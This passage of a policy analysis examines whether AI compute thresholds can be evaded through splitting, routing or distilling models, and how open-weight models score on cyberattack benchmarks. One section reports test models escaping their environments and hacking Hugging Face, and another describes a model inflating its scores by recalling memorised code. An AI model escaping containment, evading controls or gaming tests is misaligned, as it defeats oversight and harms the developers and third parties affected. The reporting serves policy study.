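A developer could also keep the models separate and use software to choose one for each question. Shi and colleagues tried this with their specialists, using a language model to pick the most suitable specialist for each question. The system averaged 40.0 or 40.8, depending on which language model chose. That was better than the public model's 36.9 but worse than the mathematics specialist alone, which scored 42.5. Wrong choices hurt performance because the specialists had lost ability outside their own fields.

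Routing worked better when the router also decided what each specialist learned. In *No Need to Talk* (2024), Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues trained a very small language model as a router for each specialist. During both training and use, each text went to the specialist whose router best predicted its opening, usually the first 256 tokens. The specialists did not start from a shared model and were not trained together at the end.

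A set of 32 specialists with 335 million parameters each reached a perplexity of 9.07. A single 1.3-billion-parameter model reached about 9.1 with slightly less total compute, 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP compared with 2.5 × 10^21 for the set. Each specialist used about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, so the set matched a model trained with roughly 28 times as much compute as any of its members. Of these experiments, this one most directly supports the idea that a developer could split a large model into many small ones.

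However, predicting text is easier to divide than most work. The opening of a legal judgment shows what kind of text will follow, so a specialist in legal text can take over. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the gains were small. A set of 32 specialists with 1.3 billion parameters each, trained with the same total compute as a single model of that size, beat it on four of five tests by 1% to 3%.

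The single model was also smaller than a developer would normally choose for that much compute. Filippova and colleagues kept it the same size as one specialist so that both systems would need about the same compute to run. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP used to train the set could have trained a single model with about 11 billion parameters. That larger model would probably have done better on the tests.

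### Narrow skills and general knowledge

Small specialised models do best when a task stays within their field. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared two specialised 7-billion-parameter models with Llama 2 13B, a general model almost twice the size of each. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B (programming) | 8.1 | 36.3 | 22.2 |
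| Llemma 7B (mathematics) | 28.0 | 33.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (general) | 16.3 | 24.5 | 40.0 |

Each specialist clearly beat the general model in its own field but scored roughly half as high on world knowledge. These specialists started from a general model and had lost some of its knowledge. Their advantage came from extra training on relevant data, and a developer could give the larger model the same training.

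A specialist needs continued general training to keep its general abilities. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned a specialist only on mathematics, its chat score fell from 48.9 to 15.7. When they mixed in general data, the score fell only to 40.9, and the model's mathematics also improved. A developer building a set of twenty specialists would have to repeat much of this general training for each one.

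DeepSeek's newer models show a similar pattern, although both are general-purpose. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the smaller Flash model uses 13 billion parameters for each token and the larger Pro model uses 49 billion. Flash performed comparably to Pro on reasoning tasks when it was given more computation for each answer. It also matched Pro on several tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. But it did worse on knowledge tasks and on the most difficult agent tasks.

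A set of small models is therefore a more plausible substitute for a large model in mathematics or programming than in work that draws on many fields. This limitation offers little protection if the regulator is worried about harm in one narrow field, since a single specialised model might be enough to cause it.

### Models that answer together or divide a task

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a system in which six open models used one another's answers to improve their own. Together they beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how much people would like a chatbot's answers, although each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is weak evidence that the system was as capable as GPT-4o, because people can prefer an answer for its style, as early attempts to imitate ChatGPT showed.

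Dividing a long task among several models is a harder test. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using the same tools and the same amount of computation per task. The best arrangement depended heavily on the work:

- In financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent.
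- In web research, a team whose members communicated directly scored 9.2% higher.
- In a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%.

Teams lose information because each member sees only part of the work and has to summarise it for the others. With a fixed computing budget, these messages also leave less computation for the task. Teams also amplified errors, by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work. Adding agents usually made the results worse once a single agent could already complete more than about 45% of a set of tasks.

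Teams can keep improving for much longer if a computer can check each part of their work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct, and splits each proof into smaller goals. Giving one team more computation worked better than starting a second, independent team until the first had made about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked in sequence, a fresh start became the better choice after about 22 calls.

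*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) studies the same choice mathematically, asking when a fixed budget does more good spread over many agents than spent on one. A simple case shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an agent's advantage over random guessing on a yes-or-no question grows with its computation x as x^β. Splitting the budget among n agents divides each agent's advantage by n^β. If their errors are independent and each agent is only slightly better than chance, a majority vote multiplies the advantage by roughly √n. The overall effect is a factor of

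n^(1/2 − β)

With twenty agents, the vote has about 1.8 times the advantage of a single agent if β = 0.3, but only about 0.55 times as much if β = 0.7. Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so real teams would gain less than this formula suggests.

All of this concerns the computation used to run models. Kim and colleagues built their teams from commercial models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the *WybeCoder* test used GPT-5. Neither study tested whether a team of models below a training threshold could equal a single model above it. If dividing the work makes even strong models worse at tasks where many steps depend on earlier ones, weaker models will probably have the same problem.

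### Shared training that a regulator could count

Developers have recently used specialists mostly as a step towards one general model. For V4, DeepSeek started from one base model, trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and agent tasks, then distilled them into a single student model. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes four specialists that started from one shared model and became teachers for a final one. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports a similar process, with some merging of parameters before distillation. All three processes begin with a large shared training run and end with a joint stage, and a regulator could count the compute used in both.

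The table compares the designs by what their models share and by the largest test of each. The compute figures are estimates from model size and training data, except for Branch-Train-Merge. Its figure assumes the chips ran at their full advertised speed for all 7,000 hours of the largest equal-compute experiment, so the true total was lower.

| Design | Shared starting model | Final joint stage | Largest test (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
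|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge (Li and colleagues) | Yes, usually half the compute | None | Under 3.2 × 10^21 | Over 3,000 times smaller |
| Specialists with small routers (Filippova and colleagues) | None | None | 1.6 × 10^22 | About 600 times smaller |
| Branch-Train-MiX (Sukhbaatar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | 1.1 × 10^23 | About 90 times smaller |
| FlexOlmo (Shi and colleagues) | Yes | Optional router training | 1.7 × 10^23 | About 60 times smaller |
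| Averaged parameters (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | None | About 8 × 10^24 | About 20% smaller |
| Specialists distilled into one model (*DeepSeek-V4*) | Yes | Yes | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | 3% smaller |

After pre-training, DeepSeek-V4 Pro was only an estimated 3 × 10^23 FLOP below the EU's threshold, so training the specialists and the final student could have pushed its total compute over. The estimate could easily be wrong by more than that.

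A shared starting model greatly limits what a developer can gain by splitting. Suppose a developer keeps each of twenty specialists below 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator counts the starting model's compute towards each. If the starting model takes half of all the compute, as in the best Branch-Train-Merge results, the whole set can use at most about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Li and colleagues found that even a starting model with a tenth of the compute helped considerably. That would raise the limit to about 6.9 × 10^25, still far below the 1.8 × 10^26 of twenty fully separate models. The limit would be stricter if the regulator added all the specialists' training together.

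The design with small routers would be the hardest to regulate by counting shared training, because its specialists share no training. A regulator would need to look at the finished product or at how the developer had divided the training data. Of the designs in the table, only this one and Branch-Train-Merge were tested with half or more of the compute split among separate models, and those tests used at most 1/600 of the compute in the EU's threshold.

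## What the record of released models shows

The experiments above used far less compute than the legal thresholds. Commercial models come much closer, and several exceed the EU's or California's threshold, but their developers rarely publish the compute used. Anthropic made a partial disclosure in December 2026.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic needed. IT之家 reports that some of the models were well below 10^26. McCandlish admitted that publishing this would help competitors but thought the subject too important to keep secret any longer.

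SB 53 therefore requires no transparency report for the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, even those that advanced the frontier. The EU's threshold probably covers some of these models. Anthropic expects a threshold of 10^25 to bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that at least some of them took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

McCandlish gave no total for any single model, and the word "most" allows for the largest to be above 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training. Anthropic has not explained whether the figure also includes the generation of synthetic data, which the European Commission's method would count.

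Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in that discussion, thinks the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Several earlier Opus models would then be below that level. These are guesses, and such guesses are hard to get right. Nesov previously estimated that the first training run of the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about the work of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but now thinks about half as many chips is more likely.

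Numerical precision is part of the difficulty. Chips can usually perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so an outsider who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, still has to guess which precision it used. California's law counts every integer or floating-point operation equally, so two developers could use the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

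backslashN considers the disclosure very bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because it suggests that smaller, unmonitored ones could soon be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods developed since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress, that would fall to 10^25 about a year later.

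### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

McCandlish gave an example of what California's threshold had missed. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of this triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, and that the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

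McCandlish attributed this gap to relying on the 10^26 threshold alone, but the law's requirements for how serious an incident must be may explain it instead. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which could refer to severity rather than training compute. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

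OpenAI's request to California also suggests that compute was not the only obstacle. In August, the company asked the state to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That amendment would not have covered the two models if they were too small to be frontier models.

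OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so McCandlish's explanation is hard to check. Both problems may apply, because even a model above 10^26 could have carried out the same hack without triggering a duty to report. Lowering the threshold might therefore not have brought this incident under the rules.

California published a review of its AI safety laws on November 18, which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned from the state's Government Operations Agency with four outside experts. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments. The main recommendations are:

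- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified procedures for shutting their models down, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

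None of these recommendations depends on a particular amount of training compute. Oversight during training and testing would address the Hugging Face case more directly than a lower compute threshold, because the models involved had not been released. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

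SB 53 separately requires California's Department of Technology to review the threshold and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." The first report is due by January 1, 2027, and then one is due every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on the first criterion but badly on the second as long as companies keep their totals secret, as the overestimates of Anthropic's compute show.

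### Estimates for other models

Training compute is best documented for open-weight models, whose developers often publish both parameter counts and the amount of training data. The table combines calculations from these figures with outside estimates. For sparse models, the calculations use only the parameters active for each token.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
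| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Calculated from published figures |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated from published figures |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Calculated from published figures |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | Calculated from published figures |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate |
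| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Disclosed |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Below 10^26 | Disclosed upper limit |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | About 10^26 | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | About 2 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |

The figure for DeepSeek-V3 can be checked against DeepSeek's report that pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The chips' peak 16-bit speed is 989 trillion operations per second, so they could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The calculated total is about 35% of this maximum, which is normal for a large training run. The model would have been below the EU's threshold even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, which is implausible.

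The figures for OpenAI and xAI rest on much weaker evidence. The GPT-4.5 figure relies on a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that each half-step in OpenAI's version numbers represents roughly ten times more pre-training compute. The GPT-5 figure is based on Epoch AI's view that the model used about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, whose total Epoch AI also had to estimate. Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence whether GPT-5 is above California's threshold.

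DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are useful for the capability test because they were released only five months apart and fall on opposite sides of the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 3.1 405B did. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored about the same as Llama on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.5 to 88.6), and higher on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond (59.1 to 51.1) and on MATH-500 (90.2 to 73.8).

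DeepSeek-V3, which fell below the threshold, matched Llama 3.1 405B, a contemporary model above it, across several kinds of task. The two models' designs explain much of the result. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, while DeepSeek-V3 is sparse and also learned some of its reasoning from an early version of R1. DeepSeek-V3 would have compared less favourably with a model whose developer used compute more efficiently than Meta did.

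Limited access to chips is enough to explain why DeepSeek trained V3 with less than 10^25 FLOP, whether or not it also had a legal motive. US export controls had restricted its supply of advanced chips, and it trained V3 on 2,048 of them in about 54 days. Reaching 10^25 FLOP at the same rate would have occupied those chips for about five and a half months.

GPT-5 is an example of a company reducing the size of its training runs for its own reasons. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because additional post-training on a smaller model promised quicker gains than another very large pre-training run. California's SB 53 is unlikely to have influenced that decision, since OpenAI released GPT-5 more than a month before the governor signed the law. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had more chips.

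### What reasoning training adds

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, shows how much post-training can change a model. In results OpenAI published in September 2024, GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems in the AIME mathematics competition, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were about 51% and 77%. OpenAI has not said how much the two models' training compute differed, and o1 also uses far more compute than GPT-4o when it answers.

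Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models such as o1 were roughly ten times more compute-efficient on some mathematics and science tests. That gain could matter a great deal near a threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 20% for post-training. The total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU's threshold, but on those tests the model would perform like a conventional one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

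Anthropic's figures separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training more directly. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pre-training loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher on the same index, 149 to 137.

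In the OpenAI comparison, a model that outside estimates put above California's threshold scored lower than one with less pre-training. The comparison is rough because Anthropic obtained its scores under differing test conditions. An index of many tests can also hide areas where the larger model was still better, such as factual knowledge.

Loss can also start falling faster without an equal speed-up in capability. The evaluation organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reports that measured capability did not speed up as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

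Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety problems. This shift is less of a problem for current compute thresholds because they also count reinforcement learning. But they count every operation equally, however much capability it adds, so a developer can still gain by moving compute from pre-training to whichever stage is currently most productive.

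### How many models cross each threshold

Forecasts of how many models the laws would cover assumed that training runs would keep growing. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made the most detailed one in 2025. They projected the total compute that companies would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen in earlier years. They expected that by the end of 2028 there would be between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 trained with more than 10^26. They gave each range a 90% chance of containing the true number.

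The record so far fits the lower part of the first range. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and about two new ones appeared each month during 2024. At that rate, there would be about 115 by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning expected the rate to rise each year, and Bertuzzi's report that tens of models were close to the EU's threshold in early 2026 suggests that it has.

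The forecast for 10^26 looks less secure. Outside estimates put only a few models above that level in 2025, so reaching even 45 would take roughly one more every month until the end of 2028. The Claude disclosure makes that pace less believable, because Anthropic is among the leading developers and most of its 2026 models did not count. It also casts doubt on existing tallies, which rely on outside estimates for most commercial models. If other companies' models also used less compute than assumed, some models now listed above 10^26 are below it.

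Dividing total spending among finished models may also overstate their size. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. The laws mostly do not cover such experiments, so a company can spend much more on computing without a matching rise in the number of its models above a threshold.

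### Companies' own distilled models

Large developers openly distil their own models, usually to offer a cheaper and faster product. Google, for example, announced in 2024 that it had distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it did not publish the compute for either.

Meta's Llama 4 family, announced in April 2025, is the clearest example of a family with models on both sides of a threshold. Its largest model, Behemoth, had 288 billion active parameters and a training set of more than 30 trillion tokens. Meta used it as the teacher for two smaller models, Maverick and Scout, which have 17 billion active parameters each. It trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion.

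The usual approximation gives training compute of at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Behemoth, 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick and 4.1 × 10^24 for Scout. That puts Behemoth, the teacher, at more than five times the EU's threshold. Meta released only the two students, Maverick and Scout, which are both below the threshold if only their own training counts.

Maverick kept much of Behemoth's measured ability with about one twenty-third of the training compute. In Meta's launch results, Maverick scored 69.8 on GPQA Diamond and Behemoth scored 73.7. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they scored 43.4 and 49.4. Behemoth was still in training, so a finished version might have had a larger lead. Scout trailed Behemoth by more, scoring 57.2 on GPQA Diamond.

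Meta trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's output probabilities, and counting the compute used to produce them could change Maverick's legal position. If Behemoth had processed all 22 trillion of Maverick's training tokens solely for that purpose, it would have used about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold even without Maverick's own training.

But Meta trained the teacher and student together, so for most of the data the same calculations served both models. The Commission's guidelines do not specify how to treat a calculation that both trains a teacher and produces data for a student, or whether output probabilities are synthetic data.

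Meta had ordinary commercial reasons to make small models. It advertised that Scout could run on a single H100 chip, which a model of Behemoth's size could not. The Commission also didn't publish its guidelines until three months after the launch. Llama 4 is therefore good evidence that distillation can put a product below a threshold, but not that Meta was trying to avoid one.

Anthropic may have similarly used a model above California's threshold to help train one below it. Nesov suggests that some of Opus 4.8's ability could come from training on the outputs of Mythos 5, a larger model that Nesov estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic has not confirmed this. If it is true, some of the efficiency that McCandlish attributes to better algorithms would depend on the compute used to train Mythos 5.

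### Accusations of unauthorised distillation

In 2026, American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to benefit unfairly from the work of American laboratories. OpenAI described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees that had hidden the source of their requests, and software written to collect the outputs of American models automatically.

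Later that month, Anthropic published more detailed allegations that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of the company's terms of service. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other companies. It also described suspicious prompts that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Such explanations would be useful for training a reasoning model. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax's accounts moved nearly half of their requests to it within a day.

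This is fairly strong evidence that somebody was collecting training data on a large scale, but it comes from a competitor that has not released the underlying records. It also does not show how much the data improved the Chinese models. Critics replied that Anthropic had trained its own models on other people's work without permission, an argument about fairness that does not dispute the facts. DeepSeek's earlier defence was that OpenAI's answers had reached its base model through ordinary web pages.

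DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to train the R1 students, so they could have helped with particular skills but probably not transformed a large model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be a very large post-training dataset. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, the total would be 160 billion tokens, or about 1% of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

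Counting the compute used to generate this data would hardly affect any model's legal status. If the Claude model had 450 billion active parameters, which is Nesov's current guess for the Opus 4 models, generating all 160 billion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 1.4% of the EU's threshold, and it would be split among three companies. This figure leaves out the teacher's own training, which made the data valuable.

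None of the accusers alleged that the Chinese companies were trying to stay below a compute threshold. A shortage of advanced chips and the wish to catch up are enough to explain their behaviour. The episode still matters for the rules because it shows that a developer can distil a model whose weights are secret, without its owner's consent or even knowledge.

### The search for actual evasion

There is no publicly documented case of a developer choosing a model's size, or splitting or distilling a model, to avoid duties under an AI law. No regulator has announced finding such a case, and no leaked plan or former employee has described one.

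By numbers alone, the closest candidate for deliberate evasion is DeepSeek-V4 Pro, whose pre-training used an estimated 3% less compute than the EU's threshold. DeepSeek had some reason to stay below it, because the AI Act exempts open-source models from certain duties only if they do not pose systemic risk. But a developer trying to stay below the threshold would have left more room for post-training, so the narrow margin looks more like a coincidence than a plan.

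If many developers were avoiding a threshold, there should be unusually many models just below it and few just above. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, at almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP, is also close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but two models are too few to show a cluster. Most of the Chinese open-weight models in the table used between a third and a half of the threshold amount, and a company constrained only by the threshold would have gone much closer to it.

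The available data are too imprecise to reveal a modest cluster of models just below the threshold. The two standard ways of estimating compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. An error of that size could make a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP appear anywhere between 6.4 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, so a cluster would be spread across both sides of the threshold. Errors can be larger for closed models, as with the Claude models. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but that list cannot show how many others are just below the threshold.

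Secrecy also makes evasion hard to prove, because proof would usually require internal documents showing that a company had planned a larger training run and reduced it because of the law. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that evasion does not happen. It is somewhat better evidence that no large developer has evaded the rules clumsily, since rivals and employees would have had reasons to expose it.

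The laws are also too new to have shaped many models. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, before enforcement had begun in the EU or New York. Developers had planned most of the models in the table before then. Several companies were competing to announce the largest training runs and computing clusters, the opposite of what evasion would require.

A company unwilling to accept a region's rules can also keep its model at full size and withhold it from that market. In 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment there. Its licence for Llama 4 then withheld rights to the multimodal models from companies and individuals based in the EU. The dispute was largely about data protection rather than compute thresholds.

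## Whether models under the lines can do serious harm

If a model is harmless, it matters little that its developer stayed under a threshold. Whether models under the thresholds are harmless is hard to test directly, because evaluators usually compare models by release date and by whether their weights are public, not by training compute. Chinese open-weight models are the best available stand-in for models under the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V4 Pro is the clearest case, since its pre-training took an estimated 3% less than 10^25 FLOP. The latest GLM models from Z.ai and Kimi models from Moonshot AI could be on either side of that threshold. They are probably below California's threshold of 10^26, because earlier Chinese models were trained with less than a tenth of that. Most of the Claude models of 2026 are also below 10^26, so some of the closed models in these comparisons may not be covered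 in California either.

### How much help each test gives

Attacking software requires finding a flaw (discovery) and using it to do damage (exploitation). Tests differ in how much of this work the model must do.

| Test | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw recognition | The relevant piece of code, already isolated | Explain what is wrong with it |
| CyberGym | A description of a known flaw | Make the program crash |
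| ExploitBench | A flawed version of part of the Chrome browser, and the fix | Build the most powerful attack it can |
| The Last Ones | Access to a simulated company network with no active defenders | Complete a 32-step attack |

Small models do best at finding software flaws when they are given the relevant code and don't have to search for it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and published examples of flaws it had found. The security company AISLE then showed the relevant code to small, cheap models, some of them open-weight, and they were able to identify several of the flaws. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* concludes that cybersecurity ability does not rise smoothly with model size. AISLE, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion, acknowledged that it had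 not tested whether the models could search a whole program by themselves. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models also received hints and a description of the flaw. A real program can run to millions of lines, so this help removed much of the difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports part of AISLE's argument. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library, which suggests that earlier tools had already found most of the flaws it could detect. Its clear advance was in exploiting flaws, where Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, 3 to 13 months). On this evidence, cheaper models in early 2026 were already useful for finding flaws but much weaker at building attacks.

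Remembering code from training can also raise a model's score on security tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Such scores may overstate what a model can do with private software it has never seen. Irregular found the same problem with closed models, so this problem alone is not a reason to dismiss the open models' results.

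### Scores on the same tasks

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with the leading American models. The table gives percentages from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CTF-Archive is a set of security puzzles, and PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
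|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Both open models were about level with the closed ones on science questions but far behind them on security tasks. A regulator that judged models by general knowledge tests would have overestimated how dangerous these two were.

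The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two open models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek-V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier, on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. So a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP could supply many of the individual skills for an attack, but was much less able to carry out a long attack unaided. AISI treats the longer simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

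Kimi K3 came closer in July. In joint tests, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, the strongest models ran code of their choice on the target, the most severe result, in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. But it finished the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, so the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

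Open models have since improved on the long tasks as well. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that Moonshot's newest model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network.

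### The lag behind the frontier

In October 2026, Epoch AI combined the results of many security tests into one index and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

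In July, AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In December it judged that the gap had broadly held, so there is little sign that open models are about to close it. The lag in general ability is shorter, averaging four months since January 2026 according to Epoch AI.

Much smaller models take longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier's general performance within a year. That finding did not cover cyberattacks, and the tests above suggest that attack skills take longer to spread than general ones.

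### Stronger attack skills from the same base model

GLM-5.3 is a difficult case for any rule based on compute. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. The table gives Z.ai's own results, as reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The ExploitGym score is the number of flaws, out of 898, that a model turned into a working attack.

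| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours per flaw | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per flaw | 39 | 130 |

Z.ai had a commercial interest in good scores, but its ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.2 agrees with the 24% that the British and American institutes measured. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That result means little, because Epoch AI had already judged that the best models were close to the maximum score. GLM-5.3 was still behind both closed models on exploitation.

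Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and added about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. By that count, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would have the same total, although one is more than twice as good as the other at building attacks. The EU and California do count post-training, but the total might still rise very little. If Z.ai's post-training had added 14%, only a model already close to a threshold would have crossed it.

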